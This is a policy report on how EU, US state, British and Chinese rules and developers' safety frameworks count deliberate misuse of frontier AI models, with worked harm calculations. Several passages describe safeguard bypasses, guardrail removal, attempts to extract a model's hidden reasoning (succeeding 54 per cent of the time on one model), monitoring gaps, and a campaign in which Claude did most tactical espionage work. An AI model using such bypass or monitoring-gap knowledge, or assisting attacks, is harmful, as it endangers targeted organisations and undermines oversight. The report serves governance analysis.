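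No one appears to have published a count of how often people break open-weight licences, and a low count would be weak evidence of compliance because developers can't monitor downloaded models. People who remove a model's refusals so that it will write ransomware are already breaking criminal law, so a licence is unlikely to deter them. It is more likely to influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect.

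Developers of hosted models have records of breaches, but outsiders see little of them. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) credited all ten developers with disclosing which uses they allowed or prohibited, but only OpenAI and Inflection with explaining how users could appeal a decision that they had broken the rules.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, including whether a company explains how it enforces its usage policy and whether it publishes statistics on enforcement. On the 36 points covering how people use the models and how companies manage the effects, companies averaged 17.8, with scores ranging from 7 to 33. How people use the models after release was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

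The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of this fall may reflect a harder test, since Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 points and made some others stricter. They also added companies and gathered the information themselves for six that submitted no report. But some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. An assessor who wants to know how often customers break the rules therefore has to rely mostly on the developer's private records.

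### Careless and deceptive customers

A security company that shares its login with a subcontractor to meet a deadline is careless. Its managers want to keep the contract, and they will probably change their habits if the developer explains the rule, gives each employee a separate login and warns them when two people seem to be sharing one. Clear guidance may prevent more of these breaches than a stricter contract, because staff who share logins have often never read the contract.

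Whoever opened the accounts alleged to be Alibaba's set out to deceive from the start, using disposable email addresses and disguising their location. They would only have used more guidance to learn what to hide. A developer can stop such customers only by checking facts they can't easily fake or by making each new account expensive.

An honest organisation can also employ a dishonest person. A hospital may pass every check and train its staff well, yet one technician could still sell access. The developer has to estimate this risk from the number of people with access, not the number of contracts. The hospital is better placed than the developer to reduce the risk.

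### How much credit a condition earns

A written condition alone should not lower a risk assessment's estimate of deliberate misuse. The 1,000 attackers in the worked example all intend to commit a crime, so their estimated number should stay the same whatever the usage policy prohibits. The developer can assume that a written rule prevents some careless breaches, but it should check its own records before estimating how many.

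A developer can claim credit for identity checks that make bans last. In the example, monitoring stops 30 of the 50 attackers who get past the safeguards, and the other 20 attempt an attack. Suppose ten of the 30 return under new names and are not caught again. Then 30 attackers get through, and expected harm rises from $400 million to $600 million a year. If identity checks keep out eight of those ten, the figure falls to $440 million. A developer can test the checks by paying people to open new accounts after a ban, as Clymer and colleagues propose. It should claim little credit if the testers succeed within a day, or if it checks identity only on accounts that already look suspicious.

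Audits are most useful for vetted customers, because the developer knows who they are and can make access depend on cooperation. An auditor can compare logins with the staff list, look for former employees who still have access, and read the logs of each person's requests to the model. These checks would find many shared logins but are less likely to catch a technician who sells access and hides it well.

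The credit also depends on how many customers the developer audits. Suppose four of 200 organisations share their logins with outsiders. An auditor who inspects 50 of the 200 at random will find one of the four on average, and has a 31 per cent chance of finding none, so a clean result would not justify assuming that everyone complies. A clean audit of all 200 could justify it, but a login shared the following week might go unnoticed until the next audit. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcements about vetted access include any audit results, so outsiders can't yet tell how much credit either programme deserves.

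## What the law requires developers to count

Much of the evidence about how customers behave is in developers' private records, and only a law can force a developer to use it. The European Union requires the most of developers. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess the harm other people could do with them, and a voluntary code explains how. US states mostly require developers to publish their own methods, while the US federal government and Britain rely largely on voluntary tests. None of these governments specifies what share of attackers a developer should expect its monitoring to miss.

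### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

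Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use, including their sources. The Act defines risk as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does, so a contract that makes a customer liable for misuse doesn't reduce the risk the developer has to assess.

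Article 55 doesn't mention misuse, but Recital 110 does. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret it, but they create no duties. Recital 110 lists "conditions of misuse", release strategies and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. It also refers to international concern about intentional misuse, including models that make it easier to develop weapons or break into computers. A developer would struggle to argue that "use" in Article 55 means only use by honest customers.

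Under Recital 114, developers should test a model, in particular before it first goes on the EU market, and then continue to assess and reduce its risks.

The definition of systemic risk still excludes a lot of misuse. A scam that costs a retired couple $50,000 is unlikely to count unless it is one of very many and depends on abilities that only leading models have. Article 55 also covers only risks "at Union level". A developer that foresaw attacks on power companies in Brazil but none in Europe might not have to count them, though few could be confident that attackers would stay away from Europe.

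### High-risk systems and the duties of deployers

The AI Act uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in a separate set of rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 3 defines it as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Guide 51 defines it similarly.

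Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants, and intends managers to read every application as well. A busy manager may reject everyone in the bottom half without reading their applications. Article 9 requires the company to estimate the risk from this kind of misuse as well as from the intended use, and to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. The company must first reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls where appropriate for what it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

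Unlike Article 55, Article 9 covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by providing adequate technical information. Under Recital 65, the company should describe foreseeable misuse in the instructions, but it doesn't have to train the system further to prevent it.

A frontier developer can't use that limit to leave out attackers it has no way of stopping. Under Article 55 the risk they pose still counts, and it may be a reason not to release the model. A developer that builds hiring software on its own frontier model would have to follow both sets of rules.

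Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

These duties give a frontier developer little reason to lower its estimate of misuse today. According to *Article 26* on a website that tracks the Act, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, they won't cover many customers. A company that uses a frontier model to look for flaws in its own software isn't necessarily running a high-risk system, and the Act doesn't count people who use AI for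 personal, non-professional purposes as deployers.

Downstream modifiers often have no such duties either. The European Commission says that someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model doesn't automatically take on all the obligations of a provider. If a small software firm accidentally weakens a model's refusals, the original developer may be the only company that had a legal duty to consider that risk.

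### Misuse in the Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves open how to carry out the assessment. Independent experts filled in the details in a code of practice, with input from more than 1,400 participants. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

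A developer that signs the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, agrees to identify a model's systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and add safeguards if they are not. It must complete this process before it releases the model in the EU. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

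Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, also co-wrote research on frontier risk and downstream developers, which earlier sections describe. So the Code and that research are not independent support for each other where they agree.

To identify risks, the developer looks at their possible sources. Some are abilities of the model, such as hacking. Others concern how the developer releases the model and who might use it, and several of these match terms in the worked calculation:

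| Possible source of risk in the Code | Term it affects in the worked calculation |
|---|---|
| The potential number and motivation of malicious actors | Serious attempts a year |
| The capacity of malicious actors | The share that safeguards and monitoring fail to stop, and uplift |
| How easily an adversary can remove the model's guardrails | The share that safeguards fail to stop |
| Release and distribution strategy | Attempts, safeguards and monitoring |
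| The vulnerability of whatever the model might affect | Harm per success |

The developer then builds scenarios from these sources and estimates the probability and severity of each risk. The Code accepts estimates in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", so a developer that expects 100 attackers and another that expects 10,000 could submit the same estimate.

The Code also includes part of the marginal-risk approach. It describes the risk from weapons and cyberattacks partly as the danger that a model will significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the damage they can do. Assessing that danger requires a comparison, but the Code doesn't specify the baseline. A developer could reach very different conclusions depending on whether it compares its model with the technology of 2023 or with models from last month.

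The developer's testers must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the people they expect to misuse it. If a scenario involves a skilled criminal group, a few simple questions from junior staff won't be enough. The testers must also give the model the tools it is likely to have when people use it.

The developer chooses which attackers to include in its misuse scenarios, and the Code sets no minimum for groups that try to misuse the model through an ordinary account. For theft of the model's weights, the Code requires the developer to plan at least for insiders and for a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months to work and up to €1 million to spend.

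### Safeguards and the safety margin

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards to hold up well enough against people who try to defeat them, given how the developer releases the model. The attacks to consider include bypasses and hostile fine-tuning, so trained refusals count for very little in an open-weight release. The Code's options include starting with vetted users, widening access gradually as monitoring results come in, and holding back the weights at first.

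The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer has to test that safeguard. This includes monitoring of requests and answers, which the Code counts as a safeguard. A developer that justified a release by claiming that its monitoring stops 60 per cent of the attackers who get past its filters would need more than a list of banned accounts as evidence for that figure.

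Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin because even good tests can be wrong. The developer must allow for changes in the model, such as new abilities that appear after the assessment, and for weaknesses in the assessment, such as testers failing to bring out everything the model could do. It must also allow for people circumventing or disabling the model's safeguards.

Adding a margin to the worked calculation could triple its expected harm of $400 million a year. A cautious developer might assume that safeguards stop only 90 per cent of attackers instead of 95, and that monitoring stops only 40 per cent of the rest instead of 60. Then 60 attackers get through instead of 20, and expected harm rises to $1.2 billion a year. If the developer's limit were $1 billion, the model would pass only if the margin were left out.

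But the margin only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and the Code sets no minimum. A less cautious developer could assume 94 and 58 per cent, which would raise its estimate to only about $500 million. The Commission would then have to judge whether that margin was adequate.

Developers also choose their own limits. For the four listed risks, they must divide risk into measurable tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do, and explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. It can withhold or withdraw the model, add safeguards, or restrict the release, for example by changing the licence. But a new licence wouldn't stop an extortion gang, so a developer that relied on one would struggle to show that the risk had fallen.

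### Monitoring and reporting under the Code

After release, the developer has to keep looking for evidence that the risk has become unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues list 11 example methods that developers can consider, including collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow, looking for signs of misuse in known malware and public forums, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy.

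The developer must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version of the model, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless an exception applies. These evaluators could find dangers that the developer's staff missed. However, none of the listed methods estimates how many breaches went undetected. The assessment reflects that uncertainty mainly through the safety margin.

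The developer explains its decision in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report has to cover:

- why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin;
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems;
- how the risk with safeguards compares with what the model can do at full capability;
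- the limits of each safeguard;
- the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

A developer releasing a model only to vetted customers might assume that they keep their logins private. It could still rely on that assumption, but officials could see it and ask for evidence. A developer offering a public service might have to acknowledge that its justification would fail if someone posted a universal bypass online. If that happened, it would have to update the report.

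A serious incident or a material change in the model's abilities or use can also require an update. The developer generally has to provide a new report on its most capable models at least every six months.

The developer normally submits the first report by the time it releases the model, but can sometimes submit it up to 15 business days later if it has already provided a shorter version. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model. It publishes only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove details that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets.

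The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The developer must later explain the causes, including any failure or circumvention of its safeguards. The deadlines run from when the developer learns of its model's involvement, but a developer of open-weight models may never learn that a gang used its model to attack a hospital.

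### The "similarly safe" rule

A developer has fewer obligations under the Code if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, known as the safe reference model. It still has to assess the new model's risks. But if the model qualifies on every systemic risk identified, the developer can skip independent outside tests, free access for outside evaluators, six-monthly updates and the public summary.

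The reference model must either have been on the market before July 2025 or have passed the Code's full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. There must be no reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must also have no known differences, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

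The Code is stricter than the company policies that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. Under the Code, a dangerous model can't serve as the standard just because it is already available. The developer must also know the reference model well. The Code assumes that developers know their own models well, and that they know another company's model well if they have everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Few developers would have all of that for a rival's closed model.

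Minor gains in ability could still accumulate, because the developer is allowed to disregard those that don't materially increase the risk, and a new model that passes the full assessment could become the reference for the next one. If the developer learns that a reference model no longer qualifies, it has six months to find another or meet all the obligations it had avoided.

The Code's rule on theft is closer to a pure marginal-risk test. A developer doesn't have to follow the Code's measures for protecting a model's weights if at least one open-weight model is more capable, presumably because a thief would have no need to steal the weaker model. Unlike the rule on safe reference models, this one doesn't depend on whether the open-weight model is acceptably safe.

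### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 binds developers whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. Until an official European standard is available, developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to find another way to show the Commission that it complies. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

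The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.AI aren't on the list. Article 55 still applies to them if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The Act has no general exemption for open-weight models at this level of risk.

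The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gave signatories a year in which it would treat incomplete compliance as good faith. It has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it can now also demand information, get access to models and order recalls. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

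Enforcement will probably determine how fully EU law requires developers to count misuse and the limits of monitoring. A developer could write one vague sentence about malicious users, or a detailed estimate with a range for each assumption, and could argue under the Code that either is "appropriate". The Commission can challenge the vague sentence, but its officials will need enough expertise to recognise unrealistic assumptions.

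### California, New York and Illinois

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), developers write their own rules and the state can penalise them for breaking those rules. Governor Newsom signed the law the year after he vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

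SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, and reviews both before release. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment. Developers must follow their own frameworks, so if a framework promises not to release a model above a certain level of risk, the state can seek a penalty when the developer breaks that promise. The law doesn't require an independent audit or bar a release because the risk is too high.

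SB 53 requires developers to count some harm by third parties. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This includes harm from a model giving someone expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer must count that risk even if the person who uses the weapon is a criminal.

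Cyberattacks, by contrast, count under this definition only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The hackers behind the GTG-1002 campaign chose their targets and approved the main steps, so a similar attack might not count even if it caused $2 billion in damage. A developer that followed only the legal definition could therefore leave out some of the worst misuse that Anthropic has seen attackers attempt.

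SB 53 also excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer doesn't have to count the risk from its model repeating instructions found in a textbook, but the exclusion doesn't apply if the only other source is a rival's AI model. This prevents the baseline of publicly available information from rising each time another company releases a dangerous model.

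The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Harm caused by another person would have counted only if the developer's actions were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those actions, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions resemble the tests courts use in negligence cases.

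The amended law drops the ban on release and largely follows California's approach. It requires developers to publish frameworks and summaries of their assessments, and it defines catastrophic risk similarly. Developers have 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. The law takes effect in January 2027. Singer and colleagues report that California's SB 53 also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, which the state adopted in SB 315.

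How much these laws reveal about misuse will depend on how detailed the frameworks have to be. If a developer writes only that it "considers malicious use", the state has very little to check. Singer and colleagues list the required level of detail among the choices California still faces. They also want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

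### US federal measures, Britain and China

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 55. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers choose whether to give the government access to their models. Government testers may find abilities that a developer missed, but the developer doesn't then have to estimate how many people will misuse them. The American AI Security Act would require government review of certain models if Congress passed it. The government can also restrict a model through export controls, as it did in June 2026 when it suspended Claude Fable 5.

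Britain also relies mainly on cooperation. AISI tests leading models and their safeguards but has no legal power to stop a release, one of the gaps the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified.

China regulates AI services for the public more directly. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment. If the provider finds that someone is using its service for illegal activity, it must act, for example by warning the user or suspending the service, and report the case to the authorities. A technical standard requires the model to refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions that it shouldn't answer, though a model could pass this test and still have safeguards that are easy to bypass.

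### What each regime makes a developer count

| Regime | Misuse by other people | Failures of safeguards and monitoring | Information or abilities available elsewhere | Bar on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Yes, if the risk is systemic | Yes, through testing and a safety margin | No general exclusion, but lighter duties for "similarly safe" models | Yes under the Code, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
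| EU rules for high-risk systems | Reasonably foreseeable misuse that design or information can reduce | As part of residual risk | No specific exclusion | Yes, if the residual risk is not acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Help with weapons of mass destruction, but not cyberattacks under meaningful human oversight | The developer describes its own method | Excludes public information, unless the only source is another foundation model | No, but the developer must follow its own framework |
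| New York's amended RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No general duty | No general duty | No general rule | No licence required |
| Britain | No general duty | Voluntary tests by AISI | No general rule | No |
| China's interim measures | The provider must act on illegal use it finds | Refusal tests with a pass mark | No general rule | Yes, for services that need a security assessment |

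## What developers count when they decide to release

The law leaves most of the estimating to developers, so the misuse they count depends largely on their own safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangers a company tests for and what it must do before it releases a dangerous model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one that covers deliberate misuse. The frameworks contain much less information about how much misuse the companies expect to miss.

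### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that improves AI itself. Each has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology, for example, if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Under the framework, OpenAI cannot release a High model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

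OpenAI staff first measure what the model can do without its safeguards. They use a version that almost never refuses, the most powerful settings and the best available tools, because a determined attacker might get the same performance from the model. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the tests should include further training. The company treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

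Outside evaluators, too, sometimes get versions of a model that don't refuse requests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of such versions by METR and SecureBio, but most outside evaluators still test models through an API and don't see the developer's internal systems.

Next, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways this release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they identify safeguards, choose how to measure the safeguards' effectiveness and set the level required. The results go into a Safeguards Report, which also assesses the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Senior management makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

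OpenAI can use three arguments to show that malicious users won't cause the harm:

| Argument | What OpenAI has to show | Term in the worked calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Malicious users can't get the dangerous help, even with a bypass | The share that safeguards fail to stop |
| Usage monitoring | OpenAI catches them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm | The share that monitoring fails to stop in time |
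| Trust-based access | The people who get access won't use it to cause the harm | Serious attempts a year |

In its monitoring argument, OpenAI allows for some harm before it closes an account, so it counts part of the misuse that gets through. But the framework doesn't specify how much harm is unacceptable, how fast a ban has to be, or how to estimate the number of people OpenAI never catches.

A developer that relies on trust in its customers needs evidence about outsiders as well as customers, as the Mythos Preview leak through a contractor showed. Under OpenAI's framework, login sharing by customers matters only if it could lead to severe harm, but OpenAI can't judge that without knowing how often it happens.

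### Which harms are large enough

OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The worked example falls far short of this. Even with no safeguards or monitoring, the attacks on power and water companies would cause $20 billion of damage a year, a tenth of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean.

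A model that could help with those attacks might still reach the High level, because the level depends on what the model can do. If it did, it would need safeguards, but under this framework OpenAI would judge them by whether they prevent a much larger disaster, and leave the $20 billion in harm to its other safety policies. California's SB 53, by comparison, sets its threshold at $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

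The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline, and its High level for biology also uses that year. A fixed baseline stops danger from building up unnoticed through small increases. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing which abilities to track.

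In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. It argued that the danger didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It still bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi, calls this argument unconvincing and points out that the previous version of the framework had a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act.

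In Europe, OpenAI has to assess manipulation because it signed the EU's code of practice, which always requires developers to do so. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how its practices meet the EU code and California's law. The two documents can define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone who wants to know which misuse OpenAI counts has to read both, though OpenAI (2026) calls the older one "the foundation" of its approach.

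### When a rival releases a similar model

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

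The EU's rule for "similarly safe" models gives a developer lighter duties only if the older model is acceptably safe, whereas OpenAI's clause applies when the rival's model is not acceptably safe.

The worked example shows how much depends on the word "meaningfully". In it, 1,000 attackers use a rival's unprotected model to carry out 15 extra attacks a year, and OpenAI's model adds another 0.1 attacks a year by raising the chance of success another half a percentage point.

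If OpenAI then relaxed its safeguards to stop half of all attempts instead of 95 per cent, 500 people would get past them. Monitoring would stop 300, and the other 200 would carry out one extra attack a year between them. OpenAI's own contribution would rise tenfold, from $100 million to $1 billion a year. But the total would rise by 6 per cent, from 15.1 attacks to 16, and OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger than the rival's. Whether the clause allowed this would depend on whether the company considered a 6 per cent increase meaningful.

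Rivals can influence a decision even when OpenAI doesn't use the clause. In every review, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' dangerous models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI has to make an announcement only if it formally lowers the protection it requires.

Anthropic has also made part of its policy depend on competitors. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This rule covers model development rather than how strong a released model's filters must be, but it similarly lets a rival's conduct affect how much risk a developer accepts.

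### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 versions of the five frameworks with the EU code. Besides OpenAI's, it reviewed these four:

| Developer and version | Misuse it covers | How it works out what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks still under evaluation | Maps possible attackers, their methods and the resulting harm |
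| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The same weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm |
| Meta, July 2025 | Cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons | Starts with a catastrophic outcome and works back to its possible causes |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use, including through bypasses | Identifies five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon |

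Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published newer policies since then.

Anthropic's 2025 policy used threat modelling at three points. Staff first considered who might attack and how, to judge whether the model was close to a dangerous level of ability. They then mapped how an adversary could misuse the released model, so they could choose safeguards. Finally, they examined how someone might steal the model's weights.

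That version treated hacking only as an emerging risk. Four months after adopting it, Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which Claude did most of the tactical work. A list of risks can become outdated quickly, even when the developer updates it every year.

Meta asked whether a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read strictly, this standard would exclude any harm that a competitor's model already makes possible, which makes it close to a pure marginal-risk test. Meta also required the harm to be plausible, catastrophic, new and impossible to repair.

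xAI was the only one of the four that the institute credited with numbers for how much malicious use is too much. Its framework set thresholds for expected deaths and economic damage. This gives outsiders something to compare an estimate with, though a threshold alone doesn't show how close a model is to it. xAI also hadn't combined its five critical steps into complete scenarios, so its policy shows which help the model must refuse but not how an attacker might put several answers together.

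The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe threat modelling in general terms but don't publish their specific methods, scenario lists or complete risk models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of their scenarios include a customer sharing a login or a banned user returning. Google DeepMind also gave no formal method for choosing which risks to cover.

The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud. Z.AI has since helped write Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models.

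### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached its framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, because early test results were so strong. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

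Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't contain that standard, because OpenAI expected to write it before any model reached the Critical level. METR's sample policy has a developer describe the safeguards for at least one level beyond its current models, so that staff don't have to invent them when a powerful model is ready for release.

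OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. Later that month it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*. Much of the framework dated back to 2023. Because OpenAI was changing its rules while applying them, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it followed them.

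On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber functions. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with ChatGPT subscribers to follow. It planned to give more defenders access, with less restrictive safeguards, through its Daybreak programme.

OpenAI took on two misuse risks by dividing access this way. The risk from the public version depends mainly on how many attackers can get past the safeguards, while the risk from the restricted functions depends on whether the approved testers keep their access to themselves. A developer could judge the testers correctly and still underestimate the danger if ordinary users could get the same help by bypassing the public version's safeguards.

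Someone could also copy Astra's abilities into another model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the copy could help with cyberattacks that the original would refuse to help with. OpenAI tested whether it could get Astra to reveal its protected reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. These steps are especially useful for training a copy. On average, 54 per cent of these attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, compared with 0.2 per cent against the later GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards.

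The difference matters to someone who needs training material in bulk. If the same rates held in ordinary use, a million attempts would produce about 540,000 pieces of reasoning from the first version and 2,000 from the second. The rates come from OpenAI's own tests, and the later result doesn't rule out a new method that works better. Someone could also train a copy on ordinary answers, without the hidden reasoning.

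The 54 per cent figure is still unusually informative because it shows how often a particular safeguard failed. It also shows a large gap in the safeguards on a model OpenAI had considered ready for release.

### How OpenAI handles misuse after release

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company combines several protections so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. They include training the model to behave as intended, limiting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring what happens. After a public release, OpenAI relies mainly on classifiers, the model's training and investigations of suspicious use.

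The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes OpenAI's safeguards against users who deliberately try to cause harm. Before OpenAI releases a leading model, it attacks the model with automated tools to check that it still resists. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. OpenAI then publishes its results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety.

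After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for users who are trying to hack, develop biological weapons or copy the model. They can combine information from several accounts, which helps against an extortion gang that splits its work across accounts. OpenAI also counts vetted access as a protection, through Daybreak and a similar programme for life scientists called Rosalind.

OpenAI investigates when a safeguard fails, even if nobody was harmed, and discloses the failure when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement among staff. A failure that did no harm might cause harm the next time, so this process could produce useful evidence about how safeguards fail, but it covers only the failures that OpenAI notices.

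OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings. An estimate of missed misuse would have to include misuse in the unmonitored settings as well as misuse that monitoring fails to detect.

### What outsiders can check

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, judges the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, with a more sensible account of how tests and safeguards fit together. But the framework doesn't say how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment". Under the framework, one manager might approve a release if the safeguards would probably hold, while another might require 99 per cent confidence.

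In their review of open problems across the industry, Ziosi and colleagues warn that new safety practices for frontier AI often don't match established risk management and may even undermine it. They also find that companies are inconsistent about publishing documents such as system cards. These documents are meant to describe a model's intended uses and limits, but a misuse assessment must also consider uses the developer did not intend.

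Developers have reasons to keep some of this private. OpenAI reserves the right to summarise or remove details to protect safety or its intellectual property. A list of the questions that still get past a filter would help an attacker, and a detailed test method might help a competitor. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study the danger from nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies may also worry that inspectors will find something that damages their reputation or exposes them to lawsuits.

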